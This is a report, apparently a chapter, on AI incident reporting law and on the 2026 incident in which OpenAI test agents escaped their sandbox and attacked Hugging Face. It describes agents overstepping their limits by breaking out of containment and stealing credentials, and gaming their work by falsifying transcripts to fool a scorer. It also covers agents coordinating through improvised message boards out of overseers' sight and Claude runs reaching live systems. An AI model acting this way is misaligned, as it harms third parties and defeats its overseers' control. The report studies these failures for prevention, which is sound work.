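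- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such risks are ones that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

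| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
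| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |

The EU limits are outer ones, and a provider that establishes a likely link sooner has to report immediately.

Neither law would have required a report in either case, because SB 53 had not taken effect and the European Commission did not expect Article 73 to apply until August 2026. The events would probably also fall outside both laws today. A 13-hour outage of a billing tool causes none of the four harms that Article 73 covers. ROME was an unreleased model, probably far below California's computing threshold, and nobody has reported that it injured anyone.

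Both laws mainly produce a record of harm that has already occurred. Only California's fourth category clearly covers a near miss, and it requires evidence of deception and of increased catastrophic risk. An agent that broke out of its sandbox without hurting anyone or hiding what it did might not meet that test.

The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, but an event counts as an AI incident only if an AI system helped to cause it. A company that mistakes its agent's traffic for an outside break-in, as the Alibaba team did at first, may therefore not know it has anything to report under these laws. The European "reasonable likelihood" standard helps only once somebody suspects the AI.

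### Liability when an agent acts without instruction

Legal responsibility for an incident can remain unclear after it is reported. After OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the AFP article *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (Digital Journal, 2026) described responsibility for an AI that acts on its own as an "untested legal question." Criminal law is hard to apply to such cases because crimes like hacking usually require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. The agent is not a legal person, and its developer may not have known what it was doing.

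Laws against "cryptojacking" also fit the ROME case poorly. They punish the unauthorised use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but TechRound noted that this agent ran on Alibaba's own. TechRound also reported the view of TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, that responsibility rests with the people who "design, deploy, authorize, or benefit from AI systems". That view does not hold the machine responsible, but it also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when four different people fill those roles.

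Civil law has moved further. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the claimant shows it is likely, and the defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

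Under these rules, the dispute over Kiro's label matters for liability as well as reputation. Amazon both made and used the agent in December 2025, so it bore the loss whichever label it chose. But if a customer's copy of Kiro deleted that customer's live environment, Amazon could cite "user error" to argue that the customer should pay.

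## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: how the warning signs were read

OpenAI has accepted that its agents were responsible in the Hugging Face case, whereas the Amazon and Alibaba cases left room for doubt about whether an AI agent was the cause. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They did it to get a high score on a test of hacking ability.

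Staff at OpenAI had noticed three earlier signs, the first more than six weeks before the break-in. They did not connect them, and when news of the attack came out, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server |
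| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network |
| 4 July, late | The internal server fails |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server |
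| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another monitoring alert starts the investigation that uncovers OpenAI's role |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies match stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

### Late May: notes on a package server

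In many of OpenAI's training runs that spring, each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The agents could reach an internal package server, which stored software they might need to install. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed for its task left a note on this server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

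By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. That day, agents in a separate research run used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, and training continued. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or explain how its members interpreted the behaviour and whom they told.

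The behaviour had an ordinary explanation. AI models in training often cheat, usually by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of a program, and OpenAI was used to finding and closing such shortcuts. Some training tasks were also impossible by accident, because a file was missing or a tool didn't work. A team that saw an agent leave a note asking for a missing file could reasonably have assumed the task was broken.

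Simply counting incidents would not have revealed the danger either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, had risen sharply.

Acting in May would have been especially useful because the models were still learning. The agents that led the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents think of the message board more readily during the July tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a new "highly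 persistent" model to 11 June. That description fits the model that led the intrusion. If it is the same one, its training began about two weeks after the internal team had seen the message board in use.

### 27 June: an alert with a correct diagnosis

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a "port sweep" in the research network, a scan that checks many entry points to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test that asks AI models to find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the test's agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, and it continued.

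The responders had a working alarm and correctly identified the source of the activity and the main mechanism, but they misjudged how much the activity mattered. Faulty instruments can explain FirstEnergy's decision in 2003 but not this one, and the responders did not blame an outsider, as the Alibaba team first did.

OpenAI has given no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Attackers commonly begin by scanning, so an alert that led back to ExploitGym might have looked like a normal part of the test. But that explanation covers only attacks on the targets the test had assigned. It doesn't explain why agents in separate runs, which were supposed to work independently, were leaving each other messages.

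The responders may also have seen only part of the activity. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the day before, and OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only in July. If the responders had known that agents controlled the server, they might have given different advice.

A pause could be justified even if they thought an escape unlikely. If stopping the test cost $50,000 in lost time and a break-in at another company cost $100 million (both figures are invented), stopping would be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in were above 1 in 2,000. An on-call engineer may still hesitate, because colleagues will immediately notice the lost time but nobody will see the break-in that the pause prevented.

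The people who led the response to the next sign did not receive what the earlier responders had learned about the message board. The June alert is still easy to overlook because OpenAI's report mentions it in the body but not in the closing table of key events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day, does not mention it.

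### 4 July: an outage and a repair

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the package server unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found accounts, repositories and scripts that should not have been there. They recognised that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software, and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

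The responders repaired the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly. But they treated the server's weakness as the problem, and gave less attention to the agents that had kept looking for weaknesses. According to the technical report, the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By then at least two groups in the company had seen the board, one in late May and one on 27 June.

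The rebuild also cleared the message board as a side effect. Woods and Patterson had warned that attempts to fix a fault change the evidence, and this repair removed the most visible symptom from the live system. The copy of the old storage may still have held the messages, but the leaders of the response did not know they had a reason to look for them.

Cook's objection to narrow remedies applies to this repair, which closed one route out of the sandbox. The agents had found another by 00:06 on 8 July, and a new message board followed that afternoon. The same kinds of task, the same very long working times and a shared server all remained.

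OpenAI took a similar view of the attack itself, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue". A security team looks for the flaw that let an intruder in and patches it, but finding out why a company's own agents are behaving like intruders requires a different kind of investigation.

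### 8–13 July: no alarm at OpenAI

The agents were online for just over three days before they obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report records no alert in that time, or at any point between 5 and 19 July. By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

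The clearest evidence was in the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and considered whether this was within its task. OpenAI already used programs to check such reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

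OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. These tests of dangerous abilities therefore had less supervision than an ordinary coding job inside the company.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's monitoring constantly produces minor security signals, most of them harmless. The company uses a language model to sort them, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, describes the early reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each too weak on its own to trigger escalation.

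Several weak signals can together be strong evidence. Suppose an intrusion is under way in one of every 10,000 hours, and each signal is five times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. A single signal raises the chance of an intrusion to about 1 in 2,000, which is too low to justify waking anyone. Six signals in the same hour multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, and raise the chance to about 61%. This assumes the signals are independent; if one faulty program can set off all six, they provide little more evidence than one.

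Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time between the first alert and the response. The intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July and continued over the weekend. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been inside for at least a day, and perhaps more than two, before anyone responded. Hugging Face's list of improvements included alerting that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that serious alerts had previously taken longer to reach someone, at least at weekends.

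Published figures for the length of the attack differ because they have different starting points. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) puts the time inside the company's systems at about two and a half days, in a passage quoted on the link page *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* gives 4.5 days, which matches the whole period covered by the recovered actions. Those actions begin on 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's own servers.

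### Why some AI models refused to help

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial AI models, which it did not name, and sent them large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they did not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

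Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

The filters had therefore slowed the victim while the attacking agents ran without them. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but it did not conclude that commercial models should drop their filters. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. That helps Hugging Face, but a smaller victim may have neither a relationship with an AI developer nor enough hardware to run a large model.

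The evidence was also hard to interpret. According to SANS, the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face wrote that it had to separate real damage from "decoy activity". SANS describes the agents as fabricating evidence without meaning to, whereas a human attacker's decoys would normally be deliberate. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped what it could do.

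### Two investigations of the same attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had correctly recognised that an autonomous AI agent was involved, but it did not know which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a downloadable model without restrictions. Both explanations assumed that a hostile person was using the AI. In fact, the attack involved two OpenAI models. OpenAI had never released the one that carried out most of the attack, and was itself running the other, a version of the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face was closer to right about the software around the model, which it thought resembled a security research tool.

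OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's timeline gives the date as 16 July.) OpenAI already held the transcripts that would have identified the attacker, but it had no reason to search them because its staff believed OpenAI might be a victim.

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July flagged unusual use of identities and permissions connected with the package server, where agents were now attacking OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's report treats this activity as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face and says it contributed nothing to it. Responders initially saw no relationship between the two.

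The agents continued while the responders investigated. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found OpenAI's internal server name and the same outside account. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system.

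This was much stronger evidence than the match in time that had linked the firewall alerts at Alibaba to particular training episodes. Credentials are long and practically unique, so two investigations will hardly ever find the same ones by chance. Two thieves could still have stolen them separately, and OpenAI's report describes a common incident as "possible" based on the credential match alone. The server name and the shared account made a coincidence very unlikely.

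OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July and no search that turned up the credentials. Hugging Face might have traced the server name to OpenAI without help, but neither company has said whether Hugging Face had recognised the name before 20 July.

OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, made its detection sound more direct than it was. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered other activity by OpenAI's agents, and learned of the connection to the attack through its exchange with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI discovered its role a week after the breach. The July statement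 did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and with starting its own reconstruction before the two teams connected.

### Changes to alerts and escalation

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

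This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had seen a need to stop it. The alert that day was not a false alarm, so the new rule would have required the on-call staff to pause the test, provided OpenAI rated such an alert as severe. On 19 July, even if notification and assessment had each taken the full 30 minutes allowed, the tests would have stopped by about 13:00, well before the agents read the 956 secrets.

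OpenAI is also writing rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which the internal team saw in May. The rules will specify which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

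A rule that pauses work by default will be disruptive if the monitors often raise false alarms. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate, but suppose that it runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and that its monitors wrongly rate one in 10,000 as a severe danger. Staff would get ten false alerts a day, each of which would need up to half an hour of urgent work and might halt a costly experiment. After some weeks, they would be tempted to raise the threshold or clear alerts too quickly, much as the night engineer muted the hospital's alarm.

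OpenAI calculated after the attack that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because the calculation was made in hindsight, it has the same weakness as VPIN's record on the flash crash. The weakness is greater if the deployed monitors include the improvements OpenAI made for its review of past runs, which were designed to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. And an alert did reach a responder in time on 27 June.

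### Whether the signs should have been enough

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, looking back, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary for general readers, it used "should" instead of "could", a larger concession because it implies that staff fell short of what the company expects of them. OpenAI also wrote in the summary that weaknesses in how it had escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

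Critics went further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The security research firm IANS presented the case as a failure of incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Horatau argued that the trouble began earlier, with the design of the sandbox. OpenAI had given a shared server with network access to agents trained to find security flaws, although engineers have known for decades to expect sandboxes to fail. On this view, the missed signs matter less because a better design would not have depended on anyone reading them correctly.

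The strongest claim appeared in The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had written only that the signals could have triggered an earlier response, which may not have prevented the breach. When the company responded on 5 July, it took the server offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the flaw it had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and made the same repair, the same events might only have happened a week earlier.

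To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to conclude more broadly from the signs that its agents would keep looking for ways out. It could then have kept the tests suspended until it had isolated them properly, or at least monitored the agents' reasoning after the restart. Anyone who knew about the message board, the June alert and the takeover of the server could have reached that conclusion on 5 July, more than five days before the agents obtained Hugging Face's secrets.

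In fairness to OpenAI's staff, each sign had an ordinary explanation at the time. Models often cheat in training, hacking tests set off security alarms, and servers fail under heavy load or have flaws. These explanations are usually correct, and a company that halted its research for every such event would get little done. None of the three early signs showed that the agents would attack another company's production systems.

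Combining the warning signs would have helped less than the example of six independent signals suggests. All of them involved agents pushing against the limits of their tests, so one innocent explanation, that models under pressure try every available shortcut, could have explained them all. But that explanation would have been a poor reason to relax, because an agent like that will use any route out of the sandbox it finds.

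The defence is reasonable for late May, when one team saw a few odd events in training, and for the first hours of the outage. It is weakest for 27 June, because the responders had already looked beyond the ordinary explanation and identified the message board.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the advice given that day was careless or sensible given limited information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined the agents' behaviour, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and were not assigned to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

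## Reconstructing what AI agents did: the investigations after the Hugging Face intrusion

Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen only fragments of the agents' activity. Afterwards, investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board. Investigators could use these records to answer most questions about what the agents did. They found it harder to establish why, because hundreds of agents took part, most gave several reasons at once, and some had falsified parts of the record.

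### Three investigators, six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the scope as the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later.

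OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By its end the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, covering agents that had used the main message board. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

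To test whether the fuller set was complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and the likely author in six more, but couldn't trace the remaining message. A sample of this size can't rule out that agents missing from the set wrote as many as 5% of the messages.

Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If the average were only two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person working full-time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had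 proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a serious loss, because investigators can often apply the but-for test to an AI model by experiment. They can put the model back in a similar situation, change one condition and see whether it behaves differently. They cannot rerun a hospital outage or the 2003 blackout in this way.

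OpenAI ran one experiment of this kind after the incident. In preliminary tests, it found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack, could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. So the sparse instructions OpenAI gives research models were probably a contributing cause.

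OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### About 1,200 agents and no indispensable leader

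Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators could trace important steps to individual agents. One set up the board after concluding that its task was impossible. It passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Another agent found working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, a way to read files from the company's servers. An agent calling itself JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands there and later coordinated much of the attack.

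The but-for test gives little support for blaming any of these agents as ringleaders. Other agents started a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Several found ways to falsify their transcripts before one of them published a method that spread. Without the main board's founder, the agents would probably still have found a way to communicate, although the attack might have gone differently.

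The model itself is a better candidate for the cause. Nearly all of the more than one thousand agents had the same training, which is a common cause of their behaviour, although their different names and tasks made them look like separate actors. So 700 agents joining an attack is much weaker evidence than 700 people independently deciding to do so. Of the 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

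Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. They searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

Even the end of the attack is partly unexplained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis classed as the main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

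### What the agents were after

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them a universal way to cheat. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

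OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were then trying to get from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents.

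Their best evidence is an analysis of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
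| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so the disagreement is about which mattered more. The analysis ranked the scorer first for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts first for roughly 30%. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The categories also overlap, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt to see how the scorer had treated it.

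OpenAI conceded much of the point in its summary for general readers, which said that in many cases, reasoning about the grader kept agents working on the Hugging Face attack days after they had found the correct flag.

The reason an agent writes down may also not be what drives its behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns against inferring bad intentions from a bad action alone, because researchers who investigated worrying behaviour further have mostly found benign explanations. A benign explanation is hard to defend here, since many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But investigators would have to rerun the test with agents that believed something else about the scorer to find out whether that belief caused the attack.

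The motive matters because the two explanations call for different precautions. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could keep solutions where agents can't reach them. That would not have stopped an agent that already had its flag and was trying to make it look legitimate. OpenAI would need to protect the scorer and train its models not to tamper with the checks on their work to stop such an agent.

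The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. If they had known this, many would probably have stopped within hours and left Hugging Face alone. But preventing the break-in is a separate problem from preventing the cheating, and OpenAI would still have recorded a large number of false successes, perhaps without noticing.

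Removing impossible tasks would help under either explanation. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Removing the unsolved tasks would not eliminate the problem completely, because the other 7% of the tasks discussed were solvable.

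OpenAI's list of three conditions fits Cook's argument that disasters need several causes. OpenAI's claim that the combination was "rare and unexpected" is less convincing, because agents had been improvising message boards since May, tasks with no legitimate solution were common, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

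The outside investigators could say little about the most basic cause, which is how training produced such a model. OpenAI says its models learned to cooperate when it trained them with an official tool for cooperation, then also cooperated where they were supposed to work alone. This explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI has examined the training data.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, were falsified in places. They showed commands or results that did not match what the agent's computer had done. The investigators think the true share is somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they found in other ways.

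Every case the investigators saw was a small and obvious test, and none hid an important step in the attack. The agents wrote that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and rarely showed interest in deceiving people. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, although anyone with the full transcript could read it.

The damage to transcripts as evidence goes beyond those 96. An investigator who reads that an agent ran a harmless command can no longer assume that it did. Better falsifications are harder to find, so one would expect a search to find only crude examples whether or not good ones existed. Wijk and colleagues reasonably answer that agents that progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment would probably have left some examples of intermediate quality, and the investigators found none. The early steps of setting up a falsification were also visible in the transcripts.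 Wijk and colleagues still do not claim to have ruled out perfectly concealed falsifications.

OpenAI's technical report seems to conflict with this finding. It acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a record other than those transcripts. The two groups published on the same day without resolving the difference, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

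Investigators usually check an unreliable record against other records. The message board was one such record, and Hugging Face's own logs were another, which OpenAI's agents did not produce. But a second record helps only if the same intruder can't alter both. By 13 July, agents had administrator rights over the package server that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators found that agents had tried to delete or change messages. They found no attempts that succeeded, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy.

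Many transcripts also had gaps, mostly where a container, the agent's isolated workspace, had reset and erased recent activity. They didn't include times for individual actions, which made it hard to tell which agent influenced which. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent checked a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

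In October 2026, METR published its conclusion that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as "security-critical infrastructure", as summarised on its *Updates* page. In practice, an agent should not be able to write to its own log, and the log should not depend on a server that the agent can reach.

A year earlier, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) had described what investigators need in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They group the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training), contextual factors (such as the task and available tools), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). Testing these explanations requires logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They recommend including some of this in every incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask for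 it. Public incident databases rarely contain an agent's reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily and consider that reasoning sensitive.

Their scheme clarifies the dispute about motives. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive error, the impossible tasks and the shared server were contextual factors, and the trained persistence was a system factor. The transcripts supplied good evidence about the error and some about the context, but outsiders lacked the documentation and access they needed to examine the system factor.

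### Automatic failure attribution

If people can't read all the transcripts, AI might be able to find the cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. They had people mark the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. They defined the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is a version of the but-for test.

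They compared three ways of using a language model to find the error: reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. Reading everything at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible, and going step by step worked best for finding the step where the error occurred. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

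A later method, described in *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025), did better by making the model reason about alternatives. The model inferred a hidden cause, proposed a correction and predicted whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in about 47% of the cases from automatically built teams of agents and 29% of the harder cases from a hand-built team. In the same comparison, earlier methods found it in about 17% and 12%.

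Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, so these percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do now. More recently, in the August investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. But that task was easier, because every message had an author to find. A failure with two sufficient causes, like the hospital outage involving both a billing program and an AI agent, has no decisive step, so a program that must name one will give a precise but misleading answer.

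These studies also measured accuracy on tasks already known to have failed. In a company that runs huge numbers of agents, the first difficulty is finding the runs worth investigating.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations in three incidents across six runs, according to a Japanese summary on TechFeed. The incidents had gone unrecognised until the review.

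The incidents involving Claude had a more ordinary explanation than the attack on Hugging Face. Claude was doing hacking exercises in an environment run by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. This suggests a failure of containment more than bad intentions, although one model, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

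Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance.

The risk for runs that had a route to the internet may be higher than six in 141,006, because a run needed such a route to reach a real system and most may have had none. For example, if only 600 runs had an open route (an invented figure), one in 100 of those reached somebody else's live system. The count of six is also a minimum, because it includes only the incidents that Anthropic's search recognised. The six runs belonged to just three incidents, so they are too few and too closely related to support a precise estimate of the risk in future tests.

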